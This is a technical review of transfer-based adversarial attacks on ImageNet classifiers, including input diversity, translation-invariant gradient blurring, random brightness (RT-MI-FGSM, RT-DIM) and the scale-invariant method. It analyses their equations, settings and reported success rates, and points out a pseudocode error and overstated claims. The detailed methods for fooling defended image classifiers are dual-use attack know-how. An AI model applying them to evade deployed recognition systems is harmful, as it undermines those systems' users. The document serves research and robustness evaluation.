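DIM grew out of a defence proposed in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017), which resizes and pads each picture at random before classifying it. In one experiment, the defender only padded a picture from 330 to 331 pixels a side, which allows four placements. Adversarial images from iterative attacks transferred poorly between placements, even though the network was the same and the picture had moved by at most one pixel in each direction. Images from one-step attacks transferred well. Iterative attacks had apparently fitted their perturbations to the exact alignment of the pixels as well as to the network's weights.

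Some of the same researchers then moved the operation into the attack. In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), each step resizes the 299-pixel image to a random size of 299 to 329 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to a 330-pixel square, placing it at a random position. This allows more than 10,000 different copies, all recognisable. With probability 1 − p, the step uses the unchanged image instead. Each step makes one random draw and does not average over several. Xie and colleagues also tried rotation and flipping, but attacks using resizing with padding transferred best.

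Their main test used a budget of 15, p = 0.5 and 5,000 images that all the networks classified correctly. The table gives success rates in percent for attacks computed on Inception-v3. The last column is the average rate across the three ensemble-adversarially trained models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-152 | Ensemble-adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
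| FGSM | 64.6 | 23.5 | 21.7 | 21.7 | 6.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 14.8 | 11.6 | 8.9 | 2.6 |
| I-FGSM with DIM | 99.9 | 35.5 | 27.8 | 21.4 | 4.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 36.6 | 34.5 | 27.5 | 7.3 |
| MI-FGSM with DIM | 99.9 | 63.9 | 59.4 | 47.9 | 11.8 |

Random resizing more than doubled I-FGSM's transfer to the ordinary networks without reducing its success on the surrogate. Resizing and momentum also seem to help in different ways, since on Inception-v4 each alone added a little over 20 percentage points to I-FGSM's success rate and together they added 49. But even the combined attack failed on almost nine images in ten against the ensemble-adversarially trained models.

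White-box success fell when Xie and colleagues used DIM to attack six networks at once and held out a seventh. With Inception-v3 held out, DIM raised I-FGSM's transfer rate from 43.7% to 69.9% but lowered its success on the six attacked networks from 96.6% to 88.9%. Raising p further increased transfer and further reduced white-box success. They recommended p = 1 for attacking a target unlike any known network.

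They also reproduced top defences from the 2017 NIPS contest, and adding DIM to MI-FGSM raised the average success rate against them from 66.4% to 73.0%. That average understates the gain in transfer, because three of the six targets were among the networks used to compute the images. On the other three, the average rose from 35.7% to 51.4%. The largest gain, from 45.7% to 69.8%, was against the defence that randomly resizes and pads images, which are the same kinds of changes DIM makes during the attack.

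Later papers use the name DIM for somewhat different operations. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *The Scissors Effect*, shrink the image to 90% of its width and height, then pad it back to full size. They found that the benefit depends on the surrogate. With an ordinary ResNet-50 and p = 1, DIM raised the average transfer rate to four other ImageNet networks from 44.0% to 58.6%. With an adversarially trained ResNet-50, which has been taught to classify adversarial images correctly, DIM lowered the rate from 76.0% to 65.7%.

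The best p also varies. On ImageNet, the ordinary surrogate gained steadily as p rose to 1. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are 32 pixels wide, an ordinary ResNet-18 gained 3.9 percentage points at p = 0.4 but only 0.5 at p = 1.

DIM both resizes the image and shifts it, because random padding changes its position in the frame. Jiang and Chen tested the two changes separately, enlarging images instead of shrinking them. For ordinary surrogates, the average transfer rate was 47.3% with neither change, 53.0% with resizing alone, 57.1% with shifting alone and 60.2% with both, so shifting helped more than resizing. For adversarially trained surrogates, the corresponding rates were 73.5%, 64.0%, 71.4% and 61.5%, so both changes reduced transfer, and resizing reduced it more.

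### Averaging over shifts by blurring the gradient

The translation-invariant method uses shifts alone. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, maximise a weighted sum of the losses on shifted copies:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x), y)$$

T_ij shifts the image by i pixels along one axis and j pixels along the other, each from −k to k, and larger shifts get smaller weights. With k = 7 there are 15 × 15 = 225 shifted copies, so a ten-step attack would need 2,250 gradient evaluations. Dong and colleagues found a way to reduce this to ten.

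By the chain rule, the gradient of each copy's loss has to move back by the amount that the picture moved:

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_z J(z, y)\Big|_{z = T_{ij}(x)}\right)$$

This is exact, apart from pixels lost at the edges. The saving comes from assuming that, for small shifts, the surrogate's gradient at the shifted picture is about the same as at the unshifted one. The attack can then compute one gradient, make shifted versions of it and take their weighted average:

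$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\left(\nabla_x J(x, y)\right) = W * \nabla_x J(x, y)$$

The star denotes convolution, which replaces each entry with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The grid of weights, W, is called the kernel. When the weights are bell-shaped, this is the Gaussian blur found in photo editors, applied to the gradient instead of the picture.

Suppose three neighbouring entries of a gradient are 6, −1 and 5, and the weights for shifts of −1, 0 and 1 are ¼, ½ and ¼. The middle entry becomes 1.5 − 0.5 + 1.25 = 2.25. Its sign has flipped, so the attack now raises that pixel's value along with its neighbours' instead of lowering it. Because the attack uses only signs, blurring can change the update where a pixel's gradient has the opposite sign from its neighbours', and the resulting perturbation has smoother patches.

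Replacing the average over shifted images with a blurred gradient assumes that the gradient stays in place on the pixel grid while the picture moves. If the surrogate's loss were instead perfectly unaffected by shifts, as the method's name suggests, moving the picture three pixels to the right would move its gradient three pixels to the right as well. Moving each gradient back would then restore the original, and the average over all shifts would be the ordinary, unblurred gradient. Dong and colleagues checked that the loss on four networks varied smoothly over shifts of up to ten pixels, but this doesn't test how the gradient moves. Li and colleagues found that actually shifting the inputs worked better than blurring the gradient, which suggests that the blur takes less computation but is an imperfect substitute.

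The blur nevertheless helped greatly against the targets Dong and colleagues designed it for. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, it raised MI-FGSM's average success rate on the three ensemble-adversarially trained models from 15.8% to 32.2%. With DIM added to the attack, the blur raised the rate from 20.5% to 43.8%. Success on defended models increased with kernel size up to about 15 × 15 and then levelled off. Weights that fell with distance worked better than equal weights for all shifts.

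Gains on ordinary networks were smaller and less consistent. The blur raised MI-FGSM's transfer rate to Inception-v4 from 47.1% to 52.4% for images made on Inception-v3, but it slightly reduced some rates when the attack also used DIM. Dong and colleagues had switched to a 7 × 7 kernel for ordinary networks, so these results come from different adversarial images than the results on defended networks. An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended has to choose one kernel for both cases.

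In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, with a ResNet-50 surrogate, blurring lowered MI-FGSM's average success on seven ordinary targets from 34.3% to 31.1% but raised it on five defences from 31.5% to 37.7%. More than half of that gain came from one defence, DiffPure, which cleans each picture with an image-generating model before classifying it.

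## How the random brightness attack works

At each step, Yang and colleagues' random brightness attack dims the image by multiplying every pixel by the same random number, then computes the gradient on that one dimmed copy. This changes the pixels' values but leaves them in place, whereas DIM and the translation-invariant method move the picture on the pixel grid. Yang and colleagues considered DIM harder to implement because it involves resizing and padding.

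### The objective

The attack looks for an image within the perturbation budget that the surrogate misclassifies even after random dimming:

$$\max_{x^{adv}} J(\theta, RT(x^{adv}; p), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x^{adv} - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

RT stands for the random transformation. With probability p, it multiplies the image's pixel values by a brightness factor r. Otherwise it leaves the image as it is.

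The factor r lies between 1/16 and 1 and is the same for every pixel in the image. Yang and colleagues give this range but not the distribution of r. If all values in the range are equally likely, the average is about 0.53, so a typical copy has roughly half the original brightness.

Dimming also shrinks the perturbation. If δ is the change the attack has made so far, the copy is r(x + δ) = rx + rδ. When r is ¼, a pixel that the attack has raised by 8 is only 2 higher in the copy than it would be without the attack. The picture's contrast shrinks by the same factor, so the perturbation stays the same size relative to the details around it.

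Even the darkest copies keep these details because the attack works with fractional values. At r = 1/16, pixel values of 201 and 203 become about 12.56 and 12.69. Saving them in an ordinary image file would round both to 13.

### RT-MI-FGSM step by step

RT-MI-FGSM uses dimming as the image change in the augmented loop. At each step, the attack draws a new r with probability p and makes the dimmed copy z = r · x_t. Otherwise, z is the current image x_t. The attack then passes z to the surrogate and completes the step as in MI-FGSM, applying the update to x_t, not z.

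Suppose a pixel still has its original value of 200, and r is 0.5. The surrogate receives 100. If the running total for this pixel is positive after adding the gradient, the attack raises the pixel from 200 to 201.6 and discards the 100.

RT-DIM also resizes and pads the copy at random after dimming it. In the notation of the augmented loop, its gradient is

$$d^{(t)} = \nabla_x J(T(RT(x_t^{adv}; p); q), y)$$

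where T is DIM's transformation and q is the probability of applying it. Yang and colleagues use the letter p for both probabilities, although the two have different values in their experiments.

| Setting | RT-MI-FGSM | RT-DIM |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation budget ε | 16 | 16 |
| Steps | 10 | 10 |
| Step size α | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Decay factor μ | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Probability of dimming | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Probability of resizing and padding | 0 | 0.5 |

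RT-MI-FGSM therefore dims the image in about five of its ten steps and leaves it unchanged in the others. RT-DIM dims it in every step and also resizes it in about half of them, so its surrogate almost never receives the current image unaltered.

Yang and colleagues found that raising the probability of dimming in RT-MI-FGSM increased transfer but reduced white-box success, so a probability of 0.5 is a compromise. In RT-DIM, transfer to adversarially trained models increased steadily with the probability.

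RT-DIM dims the image before resizing it, but the order makes no difference. Each resized pixel is a copy or weighted average of old pixels, so multiplying by r before or after resizing gives the same result. The padding is all zeros, which stay zero when multiplied by r.

### Simpler attacks as special cases

Setting the probability of dimming to 0, or fixing r at 1, turns RT-MI-FGSM into MI-FGSM and RT-DIM into DIM. Setting q to 0 turns RT-DIM into RT-MI-FGSM. Also setting the decay factor to 0 gives I-FGSM with random brightness.

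In the paper's listing of RT-DIM, line 4 dims the image and line 5 resizes it. Removing line 4 therefore gives DIM, and removing line 5 gives RT-MI-FGSM. Yang and colleagues mistakenly state the reverse.

### An error in the printed pseudocode

A more serious problem affects anyone who programs the attack from the published listings. Both the January 2021 preprint and the later journal version contain this line:

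$$x_t^{adv} = RT(x_t^{adv}; p)$$

Yang and colleagues use the same symbol for the current image and its dimmed copy. Read literally, the line replaces the current image with the dimmed copy, so the update at the end of the step starts from that copy.

Under the literal reading with r = 0.5, the line replaces the pixel of 200 with 100, and the step raises it to 101.6. The budget allows only values from 184 to 216, so clipping moves the pixel to 184. If the gradient had pointed the other way, the step would have lowered the pixel to 98.4, and clipping would still have moved it to 184. The direction of the gradient, which is all the calculation outputs, therefore no longer affects the result.

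In the first step, with r = 0.5, the same would happen to every pixel with an original value of 36 or more, leaving each exactly 16 levels darker. Only the darkest parts of the picture would keep any trace of the gradient. A later step without dimming could start to rebuild a perturbation, but the next dimming would erase most of it.

The objective places RT inside the loss and applies the budget to x^adv itself, so the dimmed copy is an input to the surrogate, not an intermediate version of the adversarial image. Xie and colleagues write DIM the same way, and their program for Inception-v3, *attack.py*, passes a resized copy to the network but adds the signed step to the unresized image.

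A literal implementation of RT-DIM would not run, because it would overwrite the current image with DIM's padded version. The padded image is 330 pixels on each side, so the attack would have to clip 326,700 values against an original image that has 268,203.

The reported results also make the literal reading unlikely. With a dimming probability of 0.5, about half of all RT-MI-FGSM attacks would dim the image in their last step, and most of those would output little more than a slightly darker photograph. Yang and colleagues report that the attack fooled the Inception-v3 surrogate 96.8% of the time, which seems implausible if so many of its outputs were like this.

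Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *Adversarial example generation with AdaBelief Optimizer and Crop Invariance* (2021), a preprint from the following month, has unambiguous pseudocode for a similar attack. The attack crops the image at random to between 279 and 298 pixels a side, pads it back to 299 and computes the gradient on this copy. The crop appears only inside the loss, and the update starts from the uncropped image. The same correction works for random brightness if the program stores the dimmed copy under a separate name, such as z.

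### Why the brightness factor cancels

Because each pixel of the copy is r times the matching pixel of the current image, the chain rule multiplies its gradient by r:

$$\frac{\partial J(r x)}{\partial x_i} = r\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}\bigg|_{z = rx}$$

A very dark copy might therefore seem to have little influence on the attack, since r = 1/16 makes its gradient sixteen times smaller. But MI-FGSM divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running total. Since r is positive and appears in every entry, it cancels:

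$$\frac{r\,\nabla_z J}{\lVert r\,\nabla_z J \rVert_1} = \frac{\nabla_z J}{\lVert \nabla_z J \rVert_1}$$

For example, let the gradient at three pixels of the copy be 4, −2 and 2, and let r be ¼. The chain rule multiplies these values by r, giving 1, −0.5 and 0.5. Their absolute values add up to 2, so the normalised gradient is 0.5, −0.25 and 0.25. Dividing the original 4, −2 and 2 by the sum of their absolute values, 8, gives the same numbers.

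A step with a dark copy therefore adds as much to the running total as a step with a bright one. In an attack without momentum, the sign function removes r instead. The factor r also cancels in RT-DIM, because it still multiplies every entry when the image is resized and padded.

Dimming changes the point at which the attack takes the gradient of the loss. MI-FGSM takes it at the current image, while RT-MI-FGSM takes it at a darker version. At the darker version, different pixels may matter, or changing the same pixels may move the loss in a different direction.

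If the surrogate's loss were exactly the same at every brightness, dimming would have no effect. In that case J(rx) would equal J(x) for every image, and differentiating both sides would give

$$r\,\nabla_z J\Big|_{z = rx} = \nabla_x J(x)$$

The left side is the gradient from the dimmed copy, and the right side is the ordinary gradient. Random brightness therefore changes the attack only to the extent that the surrogate responds differently to dimmed images.

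The cancellation also depends on using one copy per step. When Yang and colleagues combined their cropping attack with SIM, they made five copies per step, each with a brightness factor drawn at random from 0.1 to 1, and averaged the gradients before normalising. The chain rule multiplies each copy's gradient by its brightness factor, and normalising the average cannot remove the differences between these factors.

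### Darker or greyer

Multiplying pixel values by r dims the picture only if black is stored as zero, as it is when pixel values range from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. Inception networks take inputs from −1 to 1, where black is −1, white is 1 and zero is a medium grey. Multiplying these inputs by a number below 1 moves every value towards zero, so bright pixels become darker, dark pixels become brighter, and the picture loses contrast.

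On the 0 to 255 scale, the first operation changes a value v to rv, and the second changes it to 127.5 + r(v − 127.5). The table compares the two.

| Original value | Black is 0, r = ½ | Grey is 0, r = ½ | Black is 0, r = 1/16 | Grey is 0, r = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 63.8 | 0 | 119.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 88.8 | 3.1 | 122.7 |
| 200 | 100 | 163.8 | 12.5 | 132.0 |
| 255 | 127.5 | 191.3 | 15.9 | 135.5 |

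Both operations shrink the differences between pixels by the same factor, so at r = 1/16 the range from black to white covers only about 16 levels. The greyer copy is the darker one with 127.5(1 − r) added to every pixel. The chain rule multiplies the gradient by r in both cases, and normalisation removes this factor. But the surrogate's gradients may still differ, because it receives a nearly black picture in one case and a nearly uniform grey one in the other.

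The same choice affects the border that DIM adds around a resized image. *attack.py* rescales pixels to between −1 and 1 when it loads an image and then pads with zeros, so the border is grey. With pixels from 0 to 1, the same padding would be black. In both cases, multiplying by r moves the image's pixels closer to the border colour.

It is unclear whether the attack darkened images or reduced their contrast towards grey in the published results. Yang and colleagues describe a reduction in brightness from B to B · r, which suggests darkening, but neither their paper nor the description of its accompanying repository, yangbo93's *RT-DIM*, gives the pixel range. The repository description links to the same public collections of Inception models that Xie and colleagues used. The attack reduced contrast if it multiplied images already rescaled for those networks, but darkened them if it multiplied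 them before rescaling or converted them back first.

A program that works from −1 to 1 can still produce true darkening. It has to shift the values so that black is zero, multiply, and shift them back:

$$v' = r(v + 1) - 1$$

Later software does not always use the same range. The attack library adversarial-attacks-pytorch requires pixel values from 0 to 1 for its version of SIM with Nesterov momentum, so scaling them darkens the image. The same formula can therefore give the surrogate different images in different programs.

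The method's name can also mislead programmers, because TensorFlow's *tf.image.random_brightness* adds a random amount to every pixel instead of multiplying by a random factor. The amount can be positive or negative, so the function can brighten an image as well as darken it, and the differences between pixels stay the same. Adding 30 turns pixel values of 50 and 200 into 80 and 230, which are still 150 apart, whereas multiplying by ½ with black at zero turns them into 25 and 100, which are 75 apart.

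## What random brightness achieved on ImageNet

Yang and colleagues tested random brightness on 1,000 pictures from the ImageNet validation set and on seven networks. Four were ordinary (Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-101), and three were defended by ensemble adversarial training. They computed adversarial images on each ordinary network and counted the errors on all seven. Their version of DIM includes momentum, so it differs from RT-MI-FGSM only in how it changes the copy.

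According to the paper, the networks labelled all 1,000 original pictures correctly, but in the code repository's description, yangbo93 writes only that they did so for most of them. A picture that a network already mislabels will usually count as a success for every attack, so a few such pictures would slightly inflate the success rates but barely affect comparisons between attacks.

### Results from a single surrogate

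The table gives success rates in percent for attacks computed on Inception-v3. The last column is the average for the three defended models.

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Ensemble-adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 99.9 | 22.6 | 20.2 | 18.1 | 6.3 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 48.1 | 47.1 | 39.9 | 12.2 |
| DIM | 99.2 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 58.8 | 18.1 |
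| RT-MI-FGSM | 96.8 | 71.4 | 68.1 | 62.9 | 24.6 |
| RT-DIM | 93.9 | 75.3 | 72.0 | 70.4 | 31.1 |

Adding random brightness to MI-FGSM raised transfer to Inception-v4 by 23.3 percentage points and doubled the average on the defended models, without any extra gradient evaluations. Variance tuning, which needs 21 times as many, raised transfer by 28.1 points on Inception-v4 and 16.5 on the defended models in Wang and He's tests. Random brightness therefore seems to give most of the benefit of variance tuning with less than a twentieth of the gradient evaluations.

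The advantage over DIM is smaller. On Inception-v4 it is 1.8 points, or 18 images in 1,000, a difference that chance alone could produce. On the defended models it is 6.5 points.

The next table covers all four surrogates. The first number in each cell is the average success rate on the other three ordinary networks, and the second is the average on the three defended models.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | DIM | RT-MI-FGSM | RT-DIM |
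|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 45.0 / 12.2 | 64.4 / 18.1 | 67.5 / 24.6 | 72.6 / 31.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 55.1 / 15.3 | 71.7 / 21.6 | 74.0 / 35.0 | 79.4 / 45.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 60.9 / 19.9 | 75.6 / 30.5 | 75.8 / 41.0 | 73.7 / 45.0 |
| ResNet-101 | 48.7 / 17.6 | 66.2 / 26.7 | 62.7 / 28.0 | 66.4 / 34.1 |

Adding random brightness to MI-FGSM (RT-MI-FGSM) improved on plain MI-FGSM for every combination of surrogate and target. On defended targets, RT-MI-FGSM also did better than DIM, which uses random resizing, in all twelve pairings, though once by only 0.1 points. It averaged 32.1% on these targets, compared with 24.2% for DIM. On ordinary targets, it did better than DIM in eight of twelve pairings, but the averages were almost identical, at 70.0% and 69.5%, so an attacker who expects an ordinary target has little reason to prefer random brightness to DIM.

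### Where brightness did not help

With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, DIM beat RT-MI-FGSM on every ordinary target, by 71.0% to 66.5% on Inception-v3, 65.1% to 61.8% on Inception-v4 and 62.6% to 59.7% on Inception-ResNet-v2. Adding brightness to DIM changed these rates by less than half a percentage point.

With Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate, adding random brightness to DIM weakened the attack on two ordinary targets. The success rate fell from 80.6% to 77.6% on Inception-v3 and from 76.5% to 73.4% on Inception-v4. It rose by only 0.3 points on ResNet-101.

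Almost all of RT-DIM's gain over DIM on ordinary targets therefore comes from two surrogates, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. These are also the two without residual connections, but that may be a coincidence, since four networks are too few to show whether residual connections matter. On defended targets, adding brightness to DIM helped with all four surrogates, by an average of 7.4 to 23.8 points depending on the surrogate.

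Brightness also made the attacks less successful on the surrogates, the networks whose gradients they used. It lowered the average white-box success rate across the four surrogates from 99.4% for MI-FGSM to 97.1% for RT-MI-FGSM, and from 98.4% for DIM to 93.4% for RT-DIM. The largest drop was on Inception-ResNet-v2, where adding brightness to DIM lowered the rate from 98.0% to 89.6%, leaving more than a hundred pictures on which the attack failed.

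Yang and colleagues suggest that combining the two methods makes the input too random. If so, the attack may need more than ten steps to fool the surrogate, and stopping at ten could also explain the lower transfer from Inception-ResNet-v2. They used ten steps in all their experiments, so they did not test this.

Their claim that random brightness can "eliminate overfitting" overstates the result. With MI-FGSM, the success rate on Inception-v3, the surrogate, was 51.8 points higher than on Inception-v4. RT-MI-FGSM reduced the gap to 25.4 points and RT-DIM to 18.6. Part of the reduction came from a lower success rate on the surrogate, which fell by 3.1 points with RT-MI-FGSM and 6.0 with RT-DIM.

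Yang and colleagues also claim in the abstract that their method has a higher black-box success rate than other attacks based on data augmentation, on both ordinary and defended networks. Their experiments include only one such attack, DIM, and it did better than their method in several pairings. They discuss the translation-invariant method but don't test it, saying that it does much worse than DIM on ordinary networks.

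That omission matters on defended networks. Dong and colleagues had already combined DIM with their blurred gradient in 2019, and reported an average success rate of 43.8% on the three defended models, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and the same budget of 16. RT-DIM averaged 31.1% with that surrogate. The two groups may have used different images, but that would have to account for almost 13 points for RT-DIM to be the stronger attack on defended models.

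### Six surrogates at once

Yang and colleagues also computed attacks on six of the seven networks together, weighting them equally, and tested the resulting images on the seventh. They repeated this until each network had been the target once. The table shows average success rates in percent.

| Attack | The six surrogates | Ordinary network held out | Defended model held out |
|---|---|---|---|
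| I-FGSM | 98.0 | 48.2 | 15.6 |
| MI-FGSM | 98.4 | 68.9 | 25.2 |
| DIM | 89.2 | 80.9 | 47.8 |
| RT-MI-FGSM | 95.1 | 80.8 | 50.8 |
| RT-DIM | 90.1 | 83.4 | 72.1 |

The paper's most striking result is RT-DIM's average of 72.1% on the defended models, 24.3 points above DIM's. The preprint gave this gain as 23.5 points, which Yang and colleagues corrected in the 2022 journal version. In that version, it is also clear that RT-DIM's 45.5% average with a single surrogate is for Inception-v4, while the average for Inception-v3 is 31.1%.

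The 72.1% success rate applies to an attacker who has defended networks as well as ordinary ones. When one of the three defended models was the target, the other two were among the six surrogates. Two of the three are versions of Inception-v3 that differ only in the fixed networks that supplied adversarial images for their training, so an attack on one could use the gradients of a nearly identical model. RT-DIM succeeded on about 75% of pictures against each of these two, but on 65.4% against the defended Inception-ResNet-v2, which had no such close match among the surrogates. DIM had the same advantage, so that advantage alone cannot explain the 24-point difference between the attacks.

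Random brightness alone again performed about as well as DIM. On average, RT-MI-FGSM was 3.0 points better against the defended models and 0.1 points worse against the ordinary ones. DIM scored higher on two targets, Inception-v4 (82.3% to 80.9%) and the defended Inception-ResNet-v2 (41.7% to 40.7%).

Combining dimming with resizing worked much better than using either alone. But RT-DIM also dims the picture about twice as often as RT-MI-FGSM, so its improvement on defended models, from 50.8% to 72.1%, could come from the resizing, the more frequent dimming or both. The comparison between DIM and RT-DIM is cleaner because dimming is the only difference.

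Yang and colleagues write that RT-DIM did worse than DIM in white-box attacks on the six surrogates, but in their table RT-DIM did better in six of the seven experiments. The differences are at most 2.3 points. With six surrogates, then, adding brightness to DIM improved transfer without the white-box losses it caused with a single surrogate.

### How often to dim, and how much

Yang and colleagues studied the attack's settings with the same arrangement of six surrogates and one target. They varied the probability of dimming and the range of the brightness factor r. In a final experiment, they held r constant throughout each attack and varied its value. They published the results as curves.

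The first study varied the probability p from 0 to 1. For RT-MI-FGSM, it showed the trade-off between transfer and white-box success that led to the compromise of p = 0.5. For RT-DIM, success rose steadily with p only on defended targets. On the surrogates and ordinary targets, it rose, fell and then rose again. Even a low p considerably increased success on the defended models and reduced white-box success only slightly.

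An attacker interested only in transfer would therefore set p to 1 in both attacks. The published results for RT-MI-FGSM use 0.5, so they probably understate how well dimming transfers without resizing. Using 0.5 also weakens the comparison with DIM, because neither attack was at its strongest setting. Xie and colleagues had found that DIM also transfers better at higher probabilities.

The second study widened the range of r in stages, from r fixed at 1, which leaves the picture unchanged, to values between 1/16 and 1. As the range widened, RT-MI-FGSM transferred better but its white-box success rate fell. RT-DIM improved substantially on the defended models and slightly on the other models. The widest range gave the best results and became the standard setting. The study did not test whether still darker copies would work better.

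Widening the range makes the copies darker on average as well as more varied. If all values are equally likely, a range from ½ to 1 gives an average brightness of 0.75, while a range from 1/16 to 1 gives 0.53. Either the darker copies or the greater variety could be responsible for the improvement.

The third study removed the variation in brightness by using the same r at every step. This makes the attack MI-FGSM with a surrogate that always receives a darkened picture. As r rose from 1/16 towards 1, making the copies brighter, RT-MI-FGSM's success dropped sharply on defended models and rose, then fell, on ordinary targets. Its white-box success rose slightly. RT-DIM also lost much of its success on defended models, but only a little on the surrogates and ordinary targets.

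Dimming therefore helps even when it is not random. Yang and colleagues conclude that a constant r makes high success easier to achieve on ordinary networks and in black-box attacks, while a random r makes it easier in white-box attacks. This is surprising because their paper presents random transformation as the remedy for overfitting, and it is relevant to why augmentation works.

A constant r of 1/16 gives much darker copies than a random r averaging about 0.53, so an advantage for the constant setting could come from the extra darkness and would not show that randomness is useless. A fairer test would compare the random attack with one that keeps r at that average in every step.

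All three studies also measured success on networks that appear in the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those seven networks better than others. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, criticize this practice more generally. They argue that researchers often design and tune augmentation attacks with feedback from the target models, which a true black-box attacker would not have. Liu, Peng and colleagues choose their own settings using only the surrogate, by checking whether adversarial images still fool it after changes such as rotation. Yang and colleagues did not tune for transfer as hard as they could, since they kept p at 0.5 for RT-MI-FGSM.

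### The search for a replication

The code is public, but no independent group appears to have published a test of RT-MI-FGSM or RT-DIM with the original settings. Other experiments give indirect evidence about dimming and show how much results for the baseline attacks vary between groups.

The closest to a replication is an experiment by Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2021) in *Adaptive Image Transformations for Transfer-based Adversarial Attack*. They trained a small network to predict how well an attack on a given picture would transfer if it used a given combination of image changes. The training data came from attacks computed on MobileNetV2 and tested on ten other networks. For each new picture, the system selected a combination of four changes from a list of twenty.

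One of the twenty, which Yuan and colleagues call "Scale", divides every pixel value by 2^m, with m between 0 and 4. This is the same as multiplying by a factor between 1/16 and 1, the range used in random brightness. The two may differ in how often they use dark copies. The average factor is about 0.34 if all values of m are equally likely, and about 0.53 if all values of r are equally likely.

Across 1,000 pictures, the system selected Scale more often than any other change. A separate operation, "Brightness", multiplies the picture by a factor between 0.5 and 1.5. Yuan and colleagues judged it and other colour changes less effective than geometric changes such as rotation. Scale differs from Brightness mainly in that it can make the picture much darker, so the contrast fits the finding that a wider range of r improves transfer.

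However, how often the system selects a change is an imperfect measure of how useful that change is, because the system picks what it predicts will work in combination with three other changes. Yuan and colleagues did not report how much transfer the attack would lose without Scale, or how well Scale works alone with one random copy per step.

They also ran the baseline attacks on Inception-v3, with a budget of 16 and ten steps, and got higher success rates than Yang and colleagues. MI-FGSM reached 52.2% on Inception-v4, compared with 48.1% for Yang and colleagues and 43.6% for Wang and He. DIM reached 78.3%, compared with 69.6% for Yang and colleagues.

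On the three defended models, DIM averaged 24.5% in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, almost the same as RT-MI-FGSM in those by Yang and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues used a resizing probability of 0.7 instead of 0.5, and possibly different pictures, so the two attacks may not be equally good, but the result shows that changing the settings and test images can shift DIM's results by as much as the whole reported advantage of random brightness. Determining which attack transfers better would require testing both on the same pictures, each at its best settings.

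Liu, Peng and colleagues tested brightness in targeted attacks that they computed on a ResNet-50 over 900 steps. Their attack resizes blocks of the picture and applies one change chosen at random from a pool of five: a flip, or a change in brightness, contrast, saturation or hue. The brightness factor ranges from 0 to 2, so it can turn the picture black or make it brighter. Removing brightness from the pool lowered the average success rate on 14 target networks only from 83.0% to 82.7%.

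The small loss suggests that brightness adds little to an attack that already uses several other colour changes. Dimming could still be useful on its own. Removing contrast, saturation or hue also led to a loss of less than half a point, while removing all five changes together led to a loss of 8.7 points, which suggests that the colour changes can largely replace one another.

Yang and colleagues suggested that other augmentations might also strengthen attacks, and left this to future work. Yun and colleagues later tested ten individually, and none was competitive with the best existing attacks. One of them, random erasing, replaces a rectangle in the picture with random pixel values. But when they added it to an attack that already combined DIM, SIM and the translation-invariant method, average transfer from Inception-v3 rose from 81.8% to 84.9%. Gaussian noise, which adds a small random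 amount to each pixel, also worked well in the same combination when the attack averaged over 165 copies per step.

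## Averaging over fixed brightness scales

Random brightness was not the first attack to use dimmed copies. In 2019, more than a year earlier, Lin and colleagues published the scale-invariant method (SIM). At every step, SIM makes five copies of the current image, divides their pixel values by 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and follows the average of the five gradients:

$$\bar d^{(t)} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=0}^{4} \nabla_x J\left(\frac{x_t^{adv}}{2^i},\, y\right)$$

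"Scale" refers to pixel values, not image size. Nothing in the method is random, and one copy is always the current image. The average gradient over the copies replaces the single gradient in MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM.

### A loss that barely changes with brightness

Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixels of 1,000 images by different factors and recorded the average loss on four networks. The loss stayed nearly flat for factors from 0.1 to 1.3. They based the method on this result, which is their evidence for the idea that dimmed copies can stand in for additional models.

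The darkest copy has a factor of 1/16, or 0.0625, which is outside the flat range. Flatness also cannot fully explain the effect, because dimming would change nothing if the loss were the same at every brightness.

### SIM's results

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, adding SIM to NI-FGSM raised the transfer success rate on Inception-v4 from 52.6% to 76.0%. In *Admix*, Wang, He and colleagues (2021) later tested SIM with ordinary momentum, the optimiser that random brightness also uses. They attacked the same seven networks that Yang and colleagues did, with the same budget and number of steps.

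Both groups also tested DIM, so we can roughly compare SIM with random brightness. The table shows how many percentage points each method gained over DIM in its own group's experiments, averaged separately over the three ordinary and three defended targets.

| Surrogate | SIM, ordinary targets | Random brightness, ordinary targets | SIM, defended targets | Random brightness, defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
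| Inception-v3 | +7.0 | +3.1 | +11.0 | +6.5 |
| Inception-v4 | +9.7 | +2.3 | +22.9 | +13.4 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | +16.7 | +0.2 | +25.0 | +10.5 |
| ResNet-101 | −0.7 | −3.6 | +7.1 | +1.3 |

Both methods help most against defended models but do slightly worse than DIM on ordinary targets when the surrogate is ResNet-101. Two groups using different programs found this same exception, so it probably reflects how dimming works on that surrogate.

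SIM's lead is larger in every row, but it computes five gradients per step, while random brightness computes one. SIM also fooled the surrogate on at least 99.0% of images, compared with 96.4% to 98.5% for random brightness. So dimming doesn't have to reduce white-box success if the attack averages over several copies and includes the undimmed image.

### One random copy or five fixed ones

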